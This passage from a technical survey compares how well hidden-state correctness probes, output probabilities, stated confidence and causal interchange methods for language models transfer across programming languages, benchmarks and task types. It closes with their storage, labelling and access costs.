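The probe's calibration did not transfer reliably. On exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian. Kyriakou and colleagues link such changes to differences in the model's accuracy between languages, but here accuracy fell only from 27% to 22%. A common offset in the hidden states, like the $m$ above, could also explain the rise.

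### New programming languages and benchmarks

Campos and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a probe and an output signal under distribution shift. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs per problem and then judge each program with a single "yes" or "no", without reasoning. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the judging prompt to predict two separate targets, whether the program passes its tests (*program correctness*) and whether the model's yes or no is right (*verdict correctness*). Rejecting a faulty program therefore counts as a success for verdict correctness.

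The matching output signal, called confidence, is the probability of "yes" for the program target and the probability of the model's chosen reply for the verdict target.

They tested whether probes transfer across programming languages and across benchmarks. For languages, they used the same LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and put each problem in the same split, training or test, for all three. For benchmarks, they trained on either LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) or BigCodeBench (practical tasks that call software libraries) and tested on the other. They chose the probe's layer without looking at the new data. In the table of AUROCs, a "home" probe was trained on the same language or benchmark it was tested on, and a "moved" probe on a different one.

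| Model and test | Verdict: home probe | Moved probe | Confidence | Program: home probe | Moved probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, change of language | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, on BigCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, on LiveCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss, change of language | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
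| gpt-oss, on BigCodeBench | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, on LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.544 | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

When the programming language changed, the score of Qwen3-Coder's verdict probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668, still slightly above confidence, which stayed at 0.64. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.480 on BigCodeBench, about the level of guessing and below confidence at 0.552.

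Only part of the probe's fall from 0.699 on LiveCodeBench to 0.480 on BigCodeBench comes from moving it, because BigCodeBench is harder for every signal. Confidence in verdicts, which requires no training, was also much better on LiveCodeBench, at 0.672. The loss from moving the probe is therefore the difference between 0.480 and the 0.639 that a probe trained on BigCodeBench achieved.

The probe transferred better for program correctness than for verdicts. After a change of benchmark, it scored between 0.575 and 0.697 on program correctness and between 0.476 and 0.516 on verdicts. Campos and colleagues attribute this to the probe detecting hard problems. In the language experiments, a Qwen3-Coder probe that used only the problem scored 0.891, while one that also used the finished program scored 0.886. If hard problems look alike on both benchmarks, a probe that detects them will keep working.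 The explanation fits gpt-oss less well, since its probe scored 0.720 with only the problem and 0.851 with the finished program as well.

Verdicts add another difficulty, because how far to trust a "yes" depends on how many programs are correct. In one of the study's three data splits, 80.4% of gpt-oss's LiveCodeBench programs passed their tests, but the model accepted only 44.6%. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that a "yes" was right 89% of the time and a "no" only 27%. A rule that scored every "yes" above every "no" would therefore predict whether a verdict was right with an AUROC of about 0.81, nearly as good as the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, only 45.8% of programs passed, a "yes" was right 59% of the time and a "no" 64%. The same rule would score 0.47 there, and the probe transferred from LiveCodeBench scored 0.478.

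The match doesn't prove that the probe learned this rule, but it shows how a verdict predictor can do well on one benchmark and fail completely on another. This reversal doesn't occur when the target is whether the program is correct. On both benchmarks, a program is more likely to be correct if the verdict is "yes", although "yes" verdicts are more likely to be right than "no" verdicts on only one.

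Better transfer still did not make the probe the better choice. Over the eight changes of benchmark in the table, it beat confidence once, by 0.006, and Campos and colleagues advise against reading anything into single differences below 0.02. Changes of language were kinder to it, with a clear lead for gpt-oss verdicts and small or negligible ones elsewhere. (A causal variant of the probe lost less than the ordinary one on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts when the language changed.)

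### A new kind of task

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets included trivia, film roles, maths, ambiguous pronouns and the sentiment of film reviews. Most results for Mistral 7B were above 0.5, which looks like evidence of a general signal for correctness.

Two choices in the evaluation made transfer look easier than it would be in practice. The evaluation used the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, and finding them requires labels from that dataset. It also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so a probe that ranked every answer backwards counted as perfect. A user would need labels to know that the order was reversed.

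Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of an output score, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, from the probe's AUROC. When tested on the dataset it was trained on, the probe beat this score by 0.10 on trivia, 0.39 on pronouns and 0.21 on maths. On other datasets it rarely did. Most exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, where both required recalling facts or both required common sense. A probe trained on trivia also worked on maths, but one trained on maths did not work on trivia, and this is unexplained.

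A probe trained on another task usually had no higher AUROC than a score that required no training. The apparent transfer may have come from information already available in the logits, but equal AUROCs can't establish that, because two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the probes' weights. They used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA for general facts, SQuAD for reading comprehension, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for maths. In the main experiments, they trained logistic regressions on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar at three quarters of the model's depth and in two other models.

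Probes trained on any of the three general factual datasets worked on the other two, while the biology and maths probes mostly worked only on their own datasets. The probes' weight vectors followed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Over the 42 combinations of training and test dataset, similarity correlated with successful transfer at $r = 0.59$, which accounts for about 35% of the variation.

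Azizian and colleagues call the directions orthogonal, but that is too strong for many of these values. Even 0.3 is far above chance in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so such probes share something. The cosine also isn't the quantity that decides whether two probes agree. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the scores of probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

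Probes at right angles can therefore still give correlated scores, because both may pick up a direction in which the hidden states vary a lot. For these reasons, the correlation of 0.59 supports their explanation that differences in direction cause the failures, but does not show that it is correct.

They also trained sparse probes, replacing the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, and accuracy did not fall. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the dimensions they used, and most other pairs shared less than 15%. These figures, too, probably exaggerate the separation, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated dimensions and discard the others more or less arbitrarily.

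Their experiments with mixtures of tasks give more direct evidence:

- Training one probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh gave much lower AUROCs than training on the seventh.
- A weighted sum of the six other probes also fell short, even with the weights fitted on the seventh dataset. Its direction therefore lies partly outside the space that the others span.
- A more elaborate classifier, which sent each answer to some of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.
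- A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the seven specialised ones. Simply adding up the specialised probes' weights worked about as well.

The last result is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests, because one set of weights can work for seven quite different tasks if all seven were in the training data. But the probe could not generalize to a task that was not in that data.

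These failures matter most when the threshold for accepting an answer has to be set in advance. Azizian and colleagues tried to ensure that a probe trained on six datasets would accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With the default threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average and 69% at the 80th percentile of their tests. Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from held-out labelled answers, lowered these figures to 25% and 47%. A version designed for several tasks met the target on both measures, accepting 9% of wrong answers on average and 23% at the 80th percentile, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers. Its guarantee depends on the new task resembling the earlier ones, and it can't improve how well the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

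### Transfer of truth directions

Researchers have also tested whether hidden states distinguish true from false statements that the model reads rather than writes. A direction in the hidden states that separates the two is called a *truth direction*. These results are relevant to correctness probes because a probe applied at the end of an answer also classifies a finished claim. However, the model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than false statements written by someone else.

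Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained some of the most favourable results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. For Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", exam and trivia questions, and questions about a supplied passage. On the exam questions, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on those questions.

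More capable models gave more consistent directions. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

The most practical test used 20 sampled answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it rejected just over a third of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. This is a real gain for a probe trained only on simple statements, though Bao and colleagues' results do not show whether token probability would have done as well.

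Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found where such transfer fails. They made the statements harder in small steps, from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and from one arithmetic operation to three. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple facts was almost perfectly accurate on that task from layer 4. But on negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every true statement below every false one. The early layers apparently reflected whether a statement matched a familiar association, and the word "not" reversed the result. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

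Counting was a more lasting obstacle to transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on the same task. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on shorter lists largely failed to detect it. Transfer was also limited in arithmetic. A probe trained on single operations scored 0.96 on simple facts, but one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Similarly, the trivia direction worked on simple sums but failed on GSM8K.

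A change of prompt can also be a distribution shift for a probe, even when the statements stay the same. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, but probes trained without the question often did badly on hidden states produced with it.

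### Stable signals that are too weak to use

Few of these studies tested stated confidence as thoroughly as the probes, and those that did found that its performance varied and was not especially good. For Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured an AUROC for stated confidence of 0.58 on trivia and 0.91 on simple sums, where it beat the trivia direction's 0.84. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50, no better than guessing, on four of the six datasets. In the cross-lingual tests, it stayed between 0.67 and 0.75.

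Its calibration can also change a lot, as it did when Xi and colleagues moved to harder factual questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the signals on predictions about news events. On familiar sources, a probe had an ECE of 0.044 and stated confidence had 0.093. On questions from Sky Sports, which were outside the training data, the ECEs were 0.064 and 0.178. On questions from Al Jazeera, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.587.

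A signal's accuracy on the new task matters more to users than how much accuracy it lost in the transfer. With gpt-oss, the performance of confidence in verdicts barely changed between programming languages, from 0.542 to 0.536, while the probe lost more than 0.10 but was still far more useful at 0.668. On the long outputs in Stacey and colleagues' tests, sequence probability had no accuracy to lose because it started at about zero. On short answers, it was stable and more accurate than any of their transferred probes that did not also use it. Users cannot tell which of these cases applies from the scores alone, so they need some labelled answers from the new task.

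## What makes a correctness predictor transfer better?

A probe fitted on one dataset can use anything that separates right from wrong answers there, including cues that are useless elsewhere. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of methods for detecting false output, reports that more supervision often improves a detector's accuracy on familiar data but makes it transfer less well. Researchers have tried to improve transfer by varying the training data, changing what the probe predicts and limiting its inputs, each of which addresses a different possible cause of failure.

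### More varied training data

A probe that relies on cues peculiar to one dataset should transfer better if it is trained on many, because a cue that works on only one of them gets little weight. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes' inputs were the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) in Llama 2 7B Chat, taken at the last token of each answer.

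The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score about 50%. The second method subtracts the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus related datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
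| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Varied training data turned a useless probe into one that beat simply asking the model whether each answer was correct, which gave 64.8%.

The study by Azizian and colleagues, which seems to have found the opposite, mostly differs in what it compares the mixture with. Its probe trained on six datasets did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that seventh dataset. The logistic regression in the table also fell ten points short of one that had seen the test dataset.

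Liu and colleagues also started from an unusually poor probe, trained only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Such a probe could easily learn something misleading. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that one internal measure tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.27. It attributes this to the wrong answers being myths the model is confident in, whereas wrong answers in other datasets tend to come from gaps in knowledge.

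Very small mixtures can help separate the effect of the number of training datasets from the effect of their similarity to the target. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU's exam questions, a probe trained on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, had an AUROC of 0.663. One trained on SWAG, which asks how a described scene continues, had 0.547, and one trained on both had 0.682. On SWAG, a probe trained on MMLU had 0.547, and adding RACE to its training data raised this only to 0.548, compared with 0.776 for a probe trained on SWAG.

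Nearly all the transfer to MMLU therefore came from the dataset that resembled it. Ha and Vo also found that the hidden states for factual and reading questions were close to each other and separate from those for common-sense questions. A large mixture of datasets may work better mainly because it is more likely to include data similar to the target.

Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. For logistic regression, adding related datasets to the training data raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and adding the test dataset raised it by another 7.7. More than half of the second gain came from the two summary datasets. GPT-4 had apparently written the false summaries, so a probe trained on them may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. On the other six datasets, the second gain was 4.4 points.

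The amount of data per dataset mattered much less. Training on ten examples from each dataset, about 410 labels in total, worked about as well as training on 800 from each. Choosing the attention heads took another 100 examples per dataset. However, the wrong answers in these datasets were mostly distractors or text written by GPT models, so 70% accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect Llama's own mistakes.

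### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

The training target may also affect transfer. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so a probe trained to predict correctness may learn shortcuts, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which depends only on the model.

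For each training question, they saved a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy $H_i$ of those ten. They then divided the questions into low-entropy and high-entropy groups at the threshold $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i<\gamma}\bigl(H_i-\bar{H}_{\text{low}}\bigr)^2+\sum_{i:\,H_i\ge\gamma}\bigl(H_i-\bar{H}_{\text{high}}\bigr)^2$$

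where the barred terms are the two group averages. A logistic regression learned to predict the group from the hidden state. No step requires a correctness label, and the finished probe needs only one answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that matches other estimates with 41% fewer samples on average, which could make the training targets cheaper.

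Kossen and colleagues compared entropy probes with ordinary correctness probes on four question sets. On familiar data, the average difference in AUROC was between −0.020 and +0.028, depending on the model and answer length. On new datasets, the entropy probes had higher AUROC in every case, by 0.022 to 0.105. They still ranked answers less accurately than methods that sample ten answers to each new question.

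Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states reflect semantic entropy more directly than correctness, and probes did predict entropy more accurately. In another test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

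Some of the advantage may come from one unusual dataset, BioASQ, where the gap was especially large. Many of its biology questions take a yes or no answer. Such questions allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy, which a probe can predict by recognising the type of question. It is also unclear how varied the training data was in the transfer test. The probes were trained on one dataset according to the main text, and on all but one according to a figure caption.

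Semantic entropy is computed for each question, so every answer to that question has the same training label, and the probe isn't trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers "Almaty" in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the probe learns to predict a low risk of error, even if the answer is wrong.

### A score whose direction is known in advance

A trained probe must learn from data whether a high value of each feature suggests a correct or incorrect answer, and this relationship may change with the task. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) propose HeadEntropy, a score that measures how widely the model spreads its attention. They fix beforehand whether a high score suggests a correct or incorrect answer.

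At each token, an attention head gives every visible token a score $s_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $p_j$ that add up to 1. Differentiating the softmax shows how far each weight moves when a score changes:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i}=p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}=-p_i p_j \quad (i\neq j)$$

Adding up the first kind of term over all tokens gives a single measure of how easily the pattern moves:

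$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=1-\sum_i p_i^2=1-e^{-H_2},\qquad H_2=-\log\sum_i p_i^2$$

$H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. It is 0 if the head puts all its weight on one token, 0.75 if it spreads the weight evenly over four, and close to 1 if it spreads it evenly over hundreds. HeadEntropy averages $H_2$ over tokens and heads, and a lower average counts as a sign of a correct answer.

The reasoning is that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so a pattern that would still move easily suggests that the model is less familiar with the material. Ostmeier and colleagues checked this on five versions of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, saved at different points in training. Between versions, the measure fell more on trivia questions whose answers the model had just learned than on other questions. The extra fall was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035. They acknowledge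 that the measure captures only how a pattern responds to its own scores, and that real training updates depend on more than that.

HeadEntropy had an average AUROC of 0.736 over five datasets with no training, compared with 0.655 for stated confidence and 0.646 for the entropy of the output tokens. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | HeadEntropy | Stated confidence | Token entropy |
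|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.708 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.613 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.733 | 0.645 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.723 |

HeadEntropy was close to useless on Llama, the only one of the five models that did not reason before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues do not identify the reason. One possible reason is that HeadEntropy may partly measure the length of the text. A longer text gives each attention head more tokens to spread its attention over, and models often reason longer on questions they find hard. The comparison did not test this directly, because none of its nine methods was a simple token count.

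Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, the HeadEntropy probe, on the separate averages for each head. On familiar data its AUROC was 0.867, nearly the same as the 0.868 of a hidden-state probe. On other datasets, its AUROC fell by 0.131, compared with 0.299 for the hidden-state probe.

The paper is inconsistent about how untrained HeadEntropy compares with a transferred hidden-state probe. Its abstract reports that the two match, and the main text gives the hidden-state probe's AUROC as 0.739. But the appendix gives 0.62 for that probe and 0.74 for the transferred HeadEntropy probe. The detailed comparisons agree with the appendix, so 0.739 must belong to the HeadEntropy probe, and untrained HeadEntropy beat the transferred hidden-state probe by about 0.12. The hidden-state probe read the average of the final layer's hidden states, though, and one that read a middle layer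 at the answer token might have done better.

Training on labels thus improved HeadEntropy a great deal on familiar data, but on new data the trained version did no better than the plain average. Having fewer features can't fully explain HeadEntropy's smaller drop in performance, because Qwen3-32B has 4,096 attention heads, nearly as many as the 5,120 numbers in its hidden state. It seems more important that a high value means roughly the same thing for every head and on every task.

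### Reading only what controls the answer

A probe may also fail to transfer because it reads parts of the hidden state that correlate with mistakes in one dataset but don't affect the answer. Researchers can look for the parts that do affect the answer with an *interchange intervention*, which copies part of the hidden state from one run into another.

Suppose a model is asked whether an item's price lies between two bounds. In the base run, the item costs $5 and the bounds are $2 and $8, so the answer is yes. In the source run, the bounds are the same but the item costs $1, which is below the lower bound. If some part of the hidden state records whether the price exceeds the lower bound, copying that part from the source run into the base run should change the base run's answer to no.

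The relevant part is usually a *subspace*, a small set of directions that each combine many numbers. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the new hidden state is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+RR^\top(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

Researchers find $R$ by training it on many pairs of runs until the swaps produce the expected answers.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) turned this into two predictors, neither of which needs examples of wrong answers. *Counterfactual simulation* uses a new input as the source for several base runs that the model got right, and measures how reliably they switch to the answer the new input implies. The switch should work if the model handled the new input in its usual way. *Value probing* trains a classifier to read the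 variable's value from the subspace, and treats an unclear reading as a sign of error.

The tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes that made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes. The table gives AUROCs for four of them.

| Task and change | Output probability, best version | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
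|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who received something in a sentence, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Simple facts, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

An ordinary correctness probe scored 0.806 on the second task when it used the causally located features, so about half of the improvement over 0.607 came from the choice of features.

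These tests changed the wording, language or format but kept the same task, so they are narrower than a test of transfer from trivia to maths. The method also requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and the method's advantage over output probability was correspondingly small.

Campos and colleagues applied both predictors to code. They looked for the subspace that determines a model's yes-or-no verdict on a program. For this they used six directions per layer and only programs that the model had judged correctly. The value probe's score for a verdict is $|p(\text{yes})-\tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $p(\text{yes})$ is the probability of "yes" that the probe computes from the subspace. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict is right after a change of programming language or benchmark.

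| Model and change | Ordinary probe | Value probe | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, new language | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss, new language | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.691 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-Coder, to BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.453 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder, to LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss, to BigCodeBench | 0.478 | 0.599 | 0.572 | 0.598 |
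| gpt-oss, to LiveCodeBench | 0.476 | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.544 |

When the language changed, Qwen3-Coder's value probe beat the best non-causal method for each language pair by an average of 0.042 (± 0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. Neither causal method helped predict whether the program itself was correct.

Across benchmarks, the value probe mostly avoided the ordinary probe's collapse but stayed close to plain confidence. Its training may explain both results. The probe is trained only on correct verdicts and measures how clear a verdict is, so it has little chance to learn how far a "yes" can be trusted on a particular benchmark. The signal it measures resembles the model's confidence, read one step earlier.

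In Qwen3-Coder, at the layer chosen on familiar data, value probes on the learned directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random subspaces of the same size. But a subspace can control a model's verdict without predicting whether that verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, yet a value probe there scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a random subspace. Researchers therefore can't choose a layer by how well the swaps work and have to test its predictions on labelled answers.

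### Adding output probabilities to the probe

Output probabilities mean roughly the same thing across tasks, so adding them to a probe's inputs might help it transfer. Ha and Vo trained a random forest on the 4,096 numbers of a middle-layer hidden state plus four or five features computed from output probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, these features were the sorted probabilities of the four options and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and lowest token log-probability and the average and highest token entropy.

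The extra features raised the AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers, 18 for each of two models. The largest gains were on short answers. For Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on SQuAD's reading questions improved from 0.669 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. The four transfers that did not improve were all for Llama on multiple-choice questions, and all involved SWAG.

Ha and Vo call the results inconclusive and suggest that the classifier sometimes gives the new features too little weight. In most datasets, the output features contributed most to the predictions, but in Llama's SWAG probe, hidden-state features outranked them. This happens because a probe trained on one dataset learns to use whatever predicts correctness there, whether or not it will work elsewhere.

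In one experiment, researchers tried to give output features more influence by keeping only the 300 hidden-state features that correlated best with correctness. They expected output features to help most with this reduced set, less with one full layer and least with five layers. Seven of nine transfers followed that order in each of three groups, but only three of nine did in the fourth, Llama on multiple-choice questions. Selecting features by their correlation with correctness on the training dataset may keep features that predict correctness only on that dataset.

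The main comparison also omits a baseline that uses the output features alone. Stacey and colleagues found that plain sequence probability beat transferred probes on short answers, so the hybrid may have improved mostly because its score moved closer to sequence probability, which needs no probe.

### Labelling a few answers from the new task

The remaining option is to collect some labels from the new task. Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would be enough to adapt their predictors, but related experiments suggest that the number needed depends on what has to change.

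Correcting the scale of a score takes the fewest labelled examples. Platt scaling, for example, fits only two numbers. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that recalibrating classifiers began to help with dozens of labelled examples, and that the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. The classifiers were used to find errors in training data, so these figures are only a guide for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct.

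Checking a threshold can take more. If a share $a$ of $n$ accepted answers are right, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If 90% of 100 accepted answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about six percentage points either way. With 400 answers at the same accuracy, it is about three. Comparing the calibration of two models can require just as many labelled examples. In one case in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), it took about 750 to confirm which model had the lower ECE.

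Recalibration can't help if the old probe's direction is wrong for the new task. Estimates of how many labels it takes to learn a new direction vary widely. Di Cicco's probe for programming tasks did well with about 355. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a probe that predicted which replies people prefer stopped improving after about 500 labels. Ostmeier and colleagues' trained HeadEntropy probe levelled off only at around 10,000. A probe may be useful well before it stops improving, but complicated predictors can be unreliable when trained on very small sets. In *PARALLAX*, a classifier that combined several detectors was unstable with 65 labelled examples from TruthfulQA.

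Azizian and colleagues had success with one probe trained on all seven of their datasets, which suggests adding the new labels to the old training data instead of starting again.

The new labels can also be used to check whether the transferred probe is worth using. For an AUROC of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.05 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and about 0.03 with 200 of each. A hundred labels can therefore be enough to detect that a probe has fallen to chance, but several hundred are needed to tell whether its AUROC is 0.05 higher than that of token probability.

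## What does each signal cost, and which decisions justify it?

Checking an old probe requires labelling several hundred answers. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, space to store them, and retraining whenever the model changes. Sampling agreement needs none of this, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

The table compares the signals for 300-token answers from a model with 32 layers, where each hidden state has 4,096 values stored in 16 bits each.

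| Signal | Access | Labels | Storage for 10,000 answers | Extra computation per answer | After a change of model or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | Activations | Hundreds to thousands | 82 MB to 786 GB | One weighted sum | Refit for a new model; test, and often refit, for a new task |
| Output probability | Token probabilities | Only to set a threshold | About 6 MB | Almost none | Reset the threshold |
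| P(True) | Token probabilities | Only to set a threshold | One number each | One more question with a one-token reply | Reset the threshold |
| Stated confidence | Text | Only to set a threshold | One number each | About ten tokens, or more with reasoning | Retest the prompt and reset the threshold |
| Sampling agreement | Text | Only to set a threshold | The text of every sample | Nine more answers, for ten samples | Reset the threshold |

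### Access

A signal's cost matters only if the signal is available. Only some commercial services return token probabilities, so a system that relies on them may stop working when its owner switches to another service.

A probe can be used on a closed model's answers by running them through an open model and probing that model's hidden states. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, tested this method on two open models with a probe called LiLaVe. LiLaVe uses a set of decision trees to score the hidden states of the answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, then averages the 80 scores. Phi-3.5-mini wrote answers to maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B processed them, and a probe built for Llama scored its hidden states. On five problem sets, this probe's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for a probe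 on Phi's own hidden states, and the two never differed by more than 0.04.

The result agrees with *Masked by Consensus*, which found that a model's own hidden states had no advantage on maths. Hidden states did have an advantage on factual questions, so the workaround may lose more there. Llama is also the larger of the two models, and the test doesn't show whether a small open model could grade a much stronger closed model's answers.

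### Storage

One hidden state takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KB. The total depends on how many tokens and layers the experimenter saves.

| Saved data | Per answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 8 KB | 82 MB |
| One token, all 32 layers | 262 KB | 2.6 GB |
| All 300 tokens, one layer | 2.5 MB | 25 GB |
| All 300 tokens, all 32 layers | 79 MB | 786 GB |
| Log-probabilities of the 300 chosen tokens | 600 bytes | 6 MB |
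| Logits for a vocabulary of 128,000, all 300 tokens | 77 MB | 768 GB |

Output probabilities take little space only if the experimenter stores just those of the chosen tokens. The logits for the whole vocabulary take almost as much space as all 32 layers of hidden states. Experimenters rarely need to save them, because software can compute a summary such as the entropy while the model runs. Anyone who might need the logits later can save the final hidden state instead and multiply it by the model's output matrix to recover them.

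Disk space is cheap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports storing 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, and at that price the 786 GB in the table would cost less than $20 a month. Writing and reading the data is a bigger problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 TB of stored material, mostly hidden states, and saving them slowed the models substantially. Generating text and extracting the hidden states took weeks to months.

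An experimenter can avoid most of this storage by saving only the exact tokens of each answer, about 12 MB for 10,000 answers, and running the model over them again when the hidden states are needed. This is faster than the original generation because a transformer can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Another option is to save the hidden states from every layer at only one or two well-chosen tokens, which takes a few gigabytes and still allows a search for the best layer.

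These requirements apply only during training. A deployed linear probe needs only its weights, which take about 8 KB, and can discard each hidden state after scoring it.

### Labels and refitting

The number of labels a probe needs depends on its size. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a logistic regression trained on 1,000 factual questions did nearly as well as one trained on 2,000. Piotrowski's group trained LiLaVe on 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions for each problem set. They tested it against two language-model verifiers, which are separate models trained to judge answers from their text. Each verifier was trained on more than 250,000 examples.

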